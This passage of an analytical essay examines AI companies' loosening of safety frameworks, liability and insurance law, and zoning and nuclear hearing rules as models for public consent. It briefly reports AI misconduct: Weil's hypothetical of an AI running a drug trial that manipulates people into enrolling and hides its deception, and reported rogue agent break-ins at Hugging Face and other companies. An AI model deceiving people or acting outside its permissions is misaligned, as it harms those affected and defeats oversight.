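The case for loosening depends on whether the risk with one strict and one lax company is above or below 10 per cent. Nobody can measure that risk precisely enough to tell 10 per cent from 12, and the company that makes the estimate profits from the higher figure.

Anthropic has a financial reason to believe the competition argument, whether or not it is right. The company's offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

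Even a small bias could matter. Suppose the true figure is 8 per cent, so that loosening would harm the public, and an honest company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 11 per cent. The company will mistakenly put the figure above 10 per cent one time in six. If self-interest pushes every estimate up by 2 percentage points, the company will make that mistake half the time.

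A company may not lose influence by pausing. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have led to collective action. If a pause prompted the lax rival or its government to be more careful, the risk might fall below 8 per cent.

Outsiders would need evidence from inside the companies to settle this, but competition also gives the companies a reason to withhold it. When METR published its findings on Anthropic's data in November 2026, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions partly by saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat reproduces his statement). He may be right, but Zinner reports that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, which outsiders would need to check how fast the company expects to advance.

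### Replies to version 3.0

Williams and Freund think the competition problem is real, and they compare three ways of dealing with it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a commitment it won't follow.

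The temptation they describe remains, however, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing in a Risk Report that its marginal risk is small. Approval by the board and the trustees is a useful check only if they are willing to question that estimate.

Williams and Freund also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic. Many had understood the pause commitment as binding despite the escape clause, and the company had not corrected them. This complicates Karnofsky's account of how such policies work. If companies follow a policy because falling short would embarrass them, a company can avoid the embarrassment by dropping a requirement before it applies, and people will expect less of its next promise.

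The competition argument supports loosening only the safeguards that would make a company lose its position to rivals, and many safeguards are far less of a burden. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. A company could do either without waiting for its rivals.

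If the argument is sound, it also strongly supports rules that bind all developers. With the numbers that favour Anthropic, loosening its rule cuts the risk from 12 to 10 per cent, while a rule that made both companies strict would cut it to 2. A company that believed those numbers should want the common rule far more than the freedom to loosen its own. Williams and Freund make the same point about Anthropic and think its efforts to get stronger regulation fall short of what its own argument implies. They quote Karnofsky's forecast that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", but a company with Anthropic's money and public standing can do something to make it more likely.

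### The argument in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which partly tests the claim that strict rules discourage honesty. Meeting the threshold had lighter consequences than it would have had under the old policy, and Anthropic declared it met without waiting for a current model to cross it.

The declaration may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days earlier, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the company's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required doubling. Most of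 the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence in November as showing that it had.

The lighter consequences may well have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met, since a company that faced a pause could have argued for a long time over the difference between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic also had other reasons to declare it met. An outside evaluator had just published its doubts, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

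On the eve of its stock market debut on 19 November, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish brief that relays a Financial Times report. The same day, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement had at least 80 signatories when The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) covered it, and more than 1,000 within a week, by Hiscott and Hendrycks's count.

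Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* links the complaint about pledges to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic announced that change with a long explanation, so "quietly" is a poor description of it. The word better fits the November determination, since Zinner saw no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom.

The competition argument for loosening assumes that a careful company is trying to keep up with careless ones. The physicist Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, made a criticism that challenges this assumption. The National quotes him as saying that Anthropic's leaders warn in public of uncontrollable systems but boast to prospective investors that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage". If the careful company is itself setting the pace, its rivals may be lax because they are trying to keep up with it. In the example, a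 company that loosened its rules might then turn a strict rival into a lax one and raise the risk from 2 to 10 per cent.

Amodei (2026) concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company can do more to move others towards better practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such conversations those companies take much more interest in the practice. This is a plausible way for a careful company to influence its rivals, though the only evidence is his own account. He also says it works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

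Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He does want companies to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasts the 14 days Anthropic will wait before using a new model to improve later ones with the 60 to 90 days he recommends for the whole industry. By those figures, Anthropic would accept roughly a sixth to a quarter as much delay alone as it would if everyone had to wait.

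In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop. Tech Trenches objects that the waiting period exempts safety research and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

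UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law would make every company comply. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

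## Paying outsiders instead of asking them

A company that thinks loosening a safety rule would do more good than harm could offer the public money for the extra risk. If everyone willingly accepted, a vote would be unnecessary.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock claim that unanimous consent and full compensation are the same test if reaching agreement costs nothing. They use "compensation" to mean whatever payment secures a person's agreement, so everyone who receives it agrees. Their example is a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. Suppose the smoke does $80,000 of damage and a machine to remove it costs $50,000. If the householders are taxed $60,000 to pay the factory to install the machine, they gain $20,000 and the factory gains $10,000, so both will vote for the tax. If the smoke did only $30,000 of damage, no payment would satisfy both sides. Buchanan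 and Tullock would then call the externality "only apparent and not real", although the householders would still be breathing the smoke.

Under the same test, a loosening that gained the company 20 units and cost outsiders 10 in total could pass. Outsiders would vote it down if they received nothing, but if the company paid them 15, everyone would gain and could approve. A loosening that gained the company 20 but cost outsiders 100 would fail, because the company couldn't cover their loss from its gain. The company must actually pay, however. Cost-benefit analysis often requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, so it would pass the first loosening even if outsiders received nothing.

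In the chimney example, the victims pay because the factory already has a right to emit smoke. By the same reasoning, the public would have to pay an AI company to keep a safeguard.

### Bargaining with a million people

Buchanan and Tullock cite a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the most valuable outcome whoever holds the right at the start. In the example where loosening a safeguard gains the company 20 and costs outsiders 100, the safeguard stays in place either way, and only the payment depends on who holds the right. If outsiders have a right to the safeguard, the company would have to pay them at least 100 to drop it, which is more than it would gain. If the company has a right to drop the safeguard, outsiders can offer it 30 to keep it, and the company will accept.

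Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, note that even with free bargaining, the amount of noise or danger people end up with can depend on who held the right first. Holding a right makes a person richer, and a richer person may put a higher price on quiet or safety.

Coase knew that bargaining costs money. Someone has to find the people affected, explain the proposal, agree terms and check that everyone keeps to them. Suppose loosening a safety rule is worth $20 million to the company and imposes $10 of expected harm on each of a million people. If it costs $15 to reach each person and record their agreement, the company must pay $25 million in compensation and bargaining costs, so it gives up a change that would have done more good than harm. If everyone must consent, any one of the million could also demand most of the gain.

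The public has the opposite problem when the company holds the right. Suppose the expected harm is $100 per person, and $30 from each person would persuade the company to keep its safeguard. People who don't pay get the same protection as those who do, so many will refuse.

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate both problems with an imaginary tract of land, Guidacres, which a town wants for a park. Its 1,000 owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, and 100,000 townspeople would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million. The sale would benefit everyone, but owners who guess what the town is willing to pay may hold out for more than $10,000, and townspeople may pretend not to care about parks. Unlike the owners of Guidacres, people who might die in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start don't know who they are, and some of them aren't born yet.

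The public's failure to offer a developer money is therefore no evidence that it is indifferent to the risk. Buchanan and Tullock's verdict of "only apparent" assumes that organizing costs nothing.

### A right to refuse and a right to damages

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways the law can protect a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy the right without the holder's consent, as long as he pays a price set by a court or another public body. A property rule protects a homeowner against a neighbour who wants his house, but only a liability rule protects him against a government that wants to build a road through it. The government can make him leave even if the house is worth more to him than the price it pays.

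Damages are not compensation in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, because paying them secures nobody's agreement. They remove the need to negotiate beforehand with everyone at risk. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if people had a property right not to suffer accidental injury, a driver would have to buy permission in advance from everyone he might hit.

Calabresi and Melamed also explain why the law charges a thief more than the value of what he stole, adding a penalty they call an "undefinable kicker". The thief knew what he wanted and whose it was, so he could have negotiated. If he had to pay only the market price, anyone could turn another person's right to refuse into a mere right to payment.

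A board that loosens a safety framework acts deliberately, as a thief does, but like a driver who causes an accident, it doesn't know in advance whom it will hurt. Polluters are in much the same position. Calabresi and Melamed accept damages for pollution when negotiation is impractical and nobody is sure who could avoid the harm most cheaply. When it is clear who could, they see no efficiency reason to let someone do deliberate harm for a fee, and they favour injunctions or criminal penalties. A developer can surely filter dangerous requests more cheaply than millions of people can protect themselves against a new disease, which suggests that for some safeguards the public should have more than a claim to damages.

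Calabresi and Melamed describe a third kind of protection, inalienability, under which the holder may not sell the right even if he wants to. This can be justified because a sale would harm third parties in ways nobody can put an acceptable price on, or because later generations might inherit a hazard they can't reverse. On those grounds, some safeguards should not be for sale even if everyone alive today accepted the company's money.

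The public currently has neither kind of protection against the loosening itself. It has no general right to stop the board, and a small increase in danger doesn't usually entitle anyone to damages. Someone whom an AI system injures may be able to sue, so the public has a liability rule that applies only after the harm. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could go to court to prevent an existential disaster before it happened.

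The public could also have a right to stop the company if it compensates the company for its loss. Calabresi and Melamed suggest this for a factory that burns cheap, dirty coal, whose neighbours could insist on cleaner coal but would have to pay the extra cost. In the AI example, a government would forbid the harmful loosening, pay the company 20 and recover the money through taxes. The company's lost profit would be much easier to estimate than a change in the chance of a catastrophe. But a company that expected such payments would have a reason to threaten loosenings it didn't want.

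### Companies that cannot pay

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would take harm to outsiders into account even if they had no vote. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this fails when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

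Suppose an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer has $50 billion in assets and so expects to pay only $0.5 billion. It won't spend $1 billion on a precaution that removes the risk, although the precaution would save the public twice its cost. The developer will also release the model for any profit above $0.5 billion, even if the model is worth less to the world than the $2 billion of expected harm.

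| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Expected damages the company avoids | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Halves the harm to $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | None | No |
| Halves the chance, under strict liability | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| Halves the chance, under negligence | $0.4 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

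The second row may be the most worrying, because reducing a harm large enough to bankrupt the company saves the company nothing unless the harm falls below $50 billion.

The last two rows illustrate Shavell's comparison of two legal rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would count the precaution in the last row as sufficient care, buying it frees the company from liability under negligence. That is worth more to the company than halving its chance of having to pay, which is all the precaution does under strict liability. Negligence therefore gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, provided courts know what care to require.

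A harm of $200 billion is within the range that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the example, the victims of a harm at the low end of that range would recover a quarter of their losses. OpenAI also lists much larger dangers, such as a model that lets experts create a new biological threat as bad as the worst known ones, which it says could lead to millions of deaths.

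The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion. Anthropic's stock market offering valued it at $1.5 trillion, enough to cover a harm of $200 billion several times over, and its shareholders would have good reason to fear losing $200 billion. But much of that value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before the victims collected anything. If an accident killed a million people and a court awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion, and even the full $1.5 trillion would cover only 15 per cent of them.

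### Harms that damages do not reach

Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. If an attacker used an AI model, victims must show which model it was and perhaps that the safeguard the company dropped would have stopped him. If they can prove this in only one case in four, the developer in the example expects to pay $0.125 billion instead of $0.5 billion. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines a company that publishes technical details that help others catch up. A rival responds by rushing out a careless product, which hurts someone. The victim couldn't plausibly sue the first company. A victim would have the same problem suing a company whose loosening had prompted a rival to loosen too.

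Money also can't make up for a death, since the person who died can't receive it. Calabresi and Melamed observe that even someone who has lost an arm can always plausibly deny that he would have sold it for the price the court awards. People do accept money for small added risks, for example through higher wages in dangerous jobs, but a developer that pays damages afterwards hasn't offered anyone that choice.

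After the worst outcomes, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so severe that compensation wouldn't be feasible. If so, a law that made developers pay every award a court could enforce would still leave them free to ignore most of the risk.

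### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil wants strict liability for advanced AI, which American law already imposes on people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Under negligence, he explains, a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. A court is similarly unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a model at all.

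In Shavell's theory, a negligence rule works well because the court knows the right level of care, but Weil thinks nobody yet knows it for AI. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it supported holding a company liable for an actual catastrophe if the company's safety plan fell short of best practices or relevant standards and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replied that best practices might not be good enough. They might also get weaker, since companies that all loosened their frameworks together would lower the standard a court applied to each of them.

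One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that a model whose benefits exceed its risks will still be worth releasing, because customers will pay for the benefits. This is less convincing when many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. A company that paid for all the harm from its medical research but earned only part of the value of the cures would skip some research worth doing. Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem that a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

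Compulsory insurance is meant to deal with that. Few companies in this position would choose to insure themselves fully. In the example, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover is $2 billion, and three quarters of it would pay for losses that the company would otherwise leave to its victims. If the law required full cover, the company would have to pay for the whole expected harm, so it would spend $1 billion on the precaution to save the $2 billion premium.

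This works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and Shavell finds that a fully insured company then takes no care. Suppose the precaution cost only $0.3 billion. The uninsured company would buy it to avoid $0.5 billion in expected damages, but the insured one wouldn't. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also concludes that the outcome depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer could demand access to test results and security audits, but AI companies redact even the reports they publish about their own risks.

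*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, suggests requiring more insurance for more dangerous models, before training as well as before release. An AI company would then need to find an insurer willing to sell it a policy at a price it could afford. The insurer would become another party whose consent is necessary and who loses money if outsiders are hurt, much like the ninth director who opposed harmful loosenings. But an insurer worries only about losses it has agreed to cover. If the policy limit were $10 billion, it would treat a $200 billion disaster as a $10 billion one.

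Shavell also considers letting only companies with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. This would exclude some companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case, and in AI it would leave only a few very large companies. He also suggests criminal penalties, since people who have too little money to fear a fine may still fear prison.

### Punishing near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes that haven't happened. He imagines an AI system running a drug trial that can't find enough volunteers. Instead of reporting the problem, the system manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the incident also reveals that the developer released a system that deceives people. A more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could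 do far more damage. Weil would have the court award punitive damages for this larger risk, on top of the victims' compensation.

Suppose a kind of catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. Adding $10 billion to the damages for every near miss would charge developers for the whole expected harm, and a company with $50 billion could pay. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the extra charge would have to be $1 trillion, and the company could pay at most 5 per cent of it. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages would do little about the most extreme risks if near misses were rare. In that case, he would consider requiring official approval for new models, as governments do for drugs.

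One reader worried that the proposal might lead companies to prevent small incidents without making a catastrophe much less likely, and Weil agrees that this could happen. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also tend to reduce the large risk. Companies could also respond by concealing near misses. Even without the threat of a multibillion-dollar penalty, Google disclosed its model's break-ins at three companies only after a newspaper asked.

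A court would also need to estimate the risk of the catastrophe. If the break-in at Hugging Face counts as a near miss, someone has to estimate how many such break-ins to expect for every disaster, and how large that disaster would be. A tenfold error in that ratio would change the damages tenfold.

American law would have to change too. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks judges have the power to make both changes but that legislation is more likely to succeed. A legislature could also warn companies in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

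Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, seeing it mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He was still proposing strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according to an announcement by Harvard College (2026). Some proposals would instead protect companies from lawsuits if they obtained safety certification.

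### Lawsuits in 2026

Many of the AI lawsuits of 2026 concern harm to users. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, one of a growing number of cases alleging that ChatGPT encouraged or aided self-harm, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. On 14 October eight US states filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

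The break-in at Hugging Face led to lawsuits about people who had never chosen to deal with OpenAI's models. On 29 September, a public interest group sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Around the same time, US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

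California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public, and calls the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also mentions British Columbia's suit over a school shooting, in which the victims were outsiders. The province says OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT.

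Bonta wants an injunction as well as money. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian article based on the trade publication MediaPost, says Bonta argues that the potential public harm from such tests may exceed the benefit of developing the technology. An injunction would stop a dangerous practice on the public's behalf without California having to put a price on it, which is closer to a property rule than to damages. Sostav adds that the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to halt all further AI development.

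These are allegations, and none of them is about a vote to loosen a safety framework, but the claim that OpenAI misled the public could still affect such votes. If courts hold companies to what they publish about safety, a company that expects to fall short of its framework will have a legal reason to improve its safeguards, but also to loosen the framework before that happens.

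## Consent and hearing rights when a protective rule is relaxed

Victims can usually sue only after something has gone wrong, but in American zoning and nuclear licensing, people who live near a site can object before officials relax a rule that protects them.

### The 20 per cent protest

A zoning ordinance limits what owners may build in each district of a town. If the town relaxes those limits to allow a factory or a tower, the neighbours may lose a lot. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* gives zoning as the most familiar example of a decision that can badly hurt someone. Buchanan and Tullock write that a zoning board may need near-consensus among nearby owners before it changes the permitted use of a property, and they mention the "20 per cent protest rule" in a footnote.

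The rule is weaker than Buchanan and Tullock's description suggests. Under the US Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), a model law that many states copied, a town's council can normally amend its zoning by a majority vote. It needs three quarters of all its members only if the owners of 20 per cent of the land in any one of three groups sign a protest: the lots to be rezoned, the lots just behind them or the lots across the street. The exceptions that Buchanan and Tullock mention go to a separate board of adjustment, where four of the five members must agree even if nobody protests.

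So neighbours can only raise k, the number of council members who must agree to an amendment, and can't block it themselves. On a council of nine, a valid protest raises k from five to seven. Because the threshold is based on all the members and not only those present, an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If two of the nine are away, the other seven must all agree. *The NIMBY Filibuster* (Hersh, 2025), a legal history of these petitions, describes a Connecticut case in which the court counted even a vacant seat toward the total.

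The nine-director example shows what a protest rule could do for outsiders. Suppose the company needs five votes to loosen its safety framework, or seven if the public protests. The table leaves out the effort it would take the public to organize.

| Rule | Outside cost | Blocked harmless changes | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always five votes | 36.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 38.7 |
| Always seven votes | 11.6 | 0.5 | 5 | 17.1 |
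| Seven if the public protests, and it protests only harmful changes | 11.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 | **15.1** |
| Seven if the public protests, and it protests half of each kind at random | 24.1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 27.9 |
| Seven if the public protests, and it protests only harmless changes | 36.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 40.7 |

A protest rule works better than a fixed threshold of seven votes when the public can tell which changes are dangerous, because the board then saves time on the rest. If the public protests every change, the rule is equivalent to always requiring seven votes. Like any higher threshold, a protest doesn't help if the directors all vote alike.

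Councils have found ways around the protest rule. Some rezone only part of a lot and leave a strip along its edge unchanged, so that no neighbour is close enough to the rezoned part to protest. Hersh found that many courts allow this. But a New York court stopped a city from combining several separate changes into one resolution to avoid the supermajority. A company could try either method, for example by loosening a safety rule in a technical appendix that the protest rule didn't cover.

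Neighbours in another town can generally sign too, although they can't vote for the council making the decision. This is the closest zoning comes to giving outsiders a say, and it isn't always popular. Denver voters approved a measure to exclude property owners in other municipalities from protests against the city's rezonings.

### Lifting a ban and imposing one

Some cities went further and let neighbours make the decision. A Richmond ordinance required city officials to set a building line, which limits how close to the street anyone may build, whenever the owners of two thirds of the property on a block requested it. In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it deprived the owners who hadn't agreed of their property without due process of law.

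Five years later, in *Cusack v. Chicago*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that banned billboards of more than 12 square feet on mostly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the street frontage consented in writing. The billboard company objected that this left the decision to the "whims and caprices" of the neighbours. According to Hersh, the difference is that Richmond's property owners could impose a new restriction on other people, while Chicago's could only lift one that the city had already imposed.

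The distinction can depend on wording alone, since a ban that neighbours may lift and a permission that requires their consent have the same effect on someone who wants to put up a billboard. The Department of Commerce, in its notes to the 1926 act, told towns to use the first wording because the second would be void. The Supreme Court narrowed the distinction in 1928, when it struck down a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for elderly poor people in some districts only if enough neighbours consented. The Court did so partly because such a home, unlike a billboard, was not a nuisance.

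Protest petitions remained valid after these rulings. State courts have consistently held that a petition doesn't transfer the council's power to the neighbours, because enough council members can still override it.

The Chicago rule is like letting the public refuse a loosening of a company's safety framework, and the Richmond rule is like letting the public write new safeguards. A right to refuse burdens the company less, since it only holds the company to a rule it chose for itself, but it would still give outsiders far more power than a protest petition does. If outsiders could refuse any loosening, the chance that a harmful one passes, p(k), couldn't exceed the chance that they consent to it, however the directors voted.

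People have also used consent rules to exclude others. After the Supreme Court barred racial zoning in 1917, Indianapolis and New Orleans passed laws that kept Black people from moving into white neighbourhoods unless a majority of the white residents agreed. The Court struck down the New Orleans law in 1927. Hersh argues that protest petitions grew partly out of the same wish to exclude. Giving a say to everyone who feels affected can therefore protect prejudice as easily as safety, so a consent rule has to specify which harms count.

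### What protests did to housing

The best figures come from North Carolina. *Rezoning Protest Petitions Are Ripe for Reform*, a policy brief (Furth and McKinley 2022, updated 2025), cites a survey in which neighbours had protested 8 per cent of the state's rezonings. Councils approved 52 per cent of the protested proposals, compared with 76 per cent of the others. But only 5 per cent of the protested proposals won a majority and then failed for lack of a supermajority. By these figures, neighbours would protest 80 of every 1,000 rezonings, and the supermajority requirement would stop four.

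Most of the gap in approval rates therefore came from protested proposals getting fewer votes. Furth and McKinley offer three explanations: the protested proposals may have been worse, the protests may have changed council members' minds, or members may have switched sides once they saw that a proposal would fail. If protests do change minds, they can make a harmful change less likely to pass, even without a higher threshold. Protests would sway a company's directors less, because directors don't need the protesters' votes to be re-elected.

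A count of votes also misses projects that nobody proposes. The Mercatus Center's *Mostly Invisible*, a study of Texas, lists petitions against a hospital expansion, student housing and homes built by the charity Habitat for Humanity. According to Hersh, who cites the study, protests affected a quarter of the rezonings for apartment buildings in Austin during 2021 and 2022. Developers said they had stopped looking for sites in the city's richer neighbourhoods. Buchanan and Tullock would count these lost projects as decision costs, but no council records them.

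Holdouts were a problem too, because one owner often had enough land to trigger the supermajority alone. The Mercatus Center found that one owner could do so in 5 of the 16 petitions it examined in Dallas and Austin. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, a nonprofit wanted to turn the upper floors of a hotel into housing for low-income veterans. The planning commission supported the idea six to four, but Oral Roberts University and Walmart blocked it with a protest. The university owned more than half the land within 300 feet.

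These petitions weight each owner's signature by the area of his land, a crude version of the stake-weighted voting that Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend. Land area partly reflects an owner's financial stake, but tenants, who may have to live beside the new building, usually can't sign. The people who would move in can't sign either, and Furth and McKinley point out that nobody knows who they are when the council votes. Zoning has outsiders on both sides, but only those who want to keep the old rule can use the petition. A public protest against loosening a safety framework could have the same fault if, as Anthropic argues, a loosening sometimes protects people.

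Broad support can still overcome a protest. In 2021 the owners of a Manhattan condominium used New York's petition rule to protest a planned 16-storey building for the New York Blood Center. Their protest meant that three quarters of the council's members had to approve the project, and it passed by 43 votes to 5.

In a preliminary vote in 2019, Austin's council approved a new citywide zoning code by seven votes to four, two votes short of the three quarters needed to override protests by property owners. The city had argued that owners couldn't protest a change that covered the whole city. Texas courts disagreed, and also held that the city should have sent written notice to the more than 250,000 owners. Austin later redid the work and sent the notices.

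### Legislatures cut the protests back

North Carolina repealed its protest law in 2015, Wisconsin in 2023 and Montana in 2025. Texas had adopted a version of the model act in 1927, according to the state's Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), and kept part of it. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 24* (2025), in force since September 2025, neighbours who protest against a change that allows more housing need the support of the owners of 60 per cent of the land within 200 feet, up from 20 per cent. Even then, the change needs only a majority of the full council. For most other changes, and for protests by owners of the land being rezoned, the threshold is still 20 per cent and a protest that meets it still means the change needs three quarters of the council. Nobody can use a petition against a citywide rezoning any more.

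Unlike the usual protest rule, Massachusetts law makes zoning easier to loosen than to tighten. Until 2021, every rezoning there needed a two-thirds vote. Now a change that allows more housing needs only a simple majority, while most restrictions still need two thirds. If the main harm comes from blocking housing, the reasoning that favours a high k for loosening a safety framework favours a low k here.

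### Hearings on nuclear licences

In June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, let the operator of Three Mile Island release radioactive krypton gas into the air. The gas had been trapped in the reactor building since the 1979 accident. Opponents of the release, including Steven Sholly, wanted a hearing first. The Atomic Energy Act lets anyone request a hearing if a licence amendment may affect their interests, but the NRC said it could act without one because the release involved no significant hazard.

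In *Sholly v. NRC* (1980), a federal appeals court ruled that if an affected person requested a hearing, the NRC had to hold it before the amendment took effect, however small the hazard. The ruling came in November, months after the operator had released the gas.

If that ruling had stood, one qualified objector could have delayed even a trivial amendment. In January 1983 Congress changed the law so that the NRC may put an amendment into effect at once and hold the hearing afterwards, if it finds that the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". The Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court's decision.

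The NRC's regulations set out the test. The agency can make this finding only if running the plant under the amended licence would not:

1. significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the plant's safety analysis already covers,
2. create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident, or
3. significantly reduce a margin of safety.

The plant's owner supplies its own analysis of these questions, but the NRC's staff decide. They normally publish a proposed finding, take public comments for 30 days and consult the state where the plant is. In an emergency they can skip the notice. Objectors can't appeal the staff's finding within the agency, although a court can overturn it. In 1986 another appeals court ruled that the NRC should have held a hearing before it let the Diablo Canyon plant in California store spent fuel more densely, because the new racks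 might collide in an earthquake, a new kind of accident.

A hearing request can therefore delay an amendment only if the NRC hasn't made the finding. If it has, the plant runs under the new terms during the hearing. If the objectors win, the NRC can reverse the amendment but not any harm already done, just as nobody could have recovered the krypton.

In a hearing, objectors present evidence to a panel of judges, who can reject the amendment or attach conditions to it. Unlike a zoning protest, a hearing doesn't raise the number of officials who must agree. For it to lower the chance that a harmful change survives, the evidence must be good and the judges must be willing to act on it. A hearing raises decision costs because both sides need lawyers and experts. Holding it after the change takes effect avoids delaying the change, but outsiders bear the risk in the meantime.

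Nuclear hearings are under some of the same pressure as zoning protests. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings, as part of an effort to build more reactors.

### Sorting changes to a safety framework

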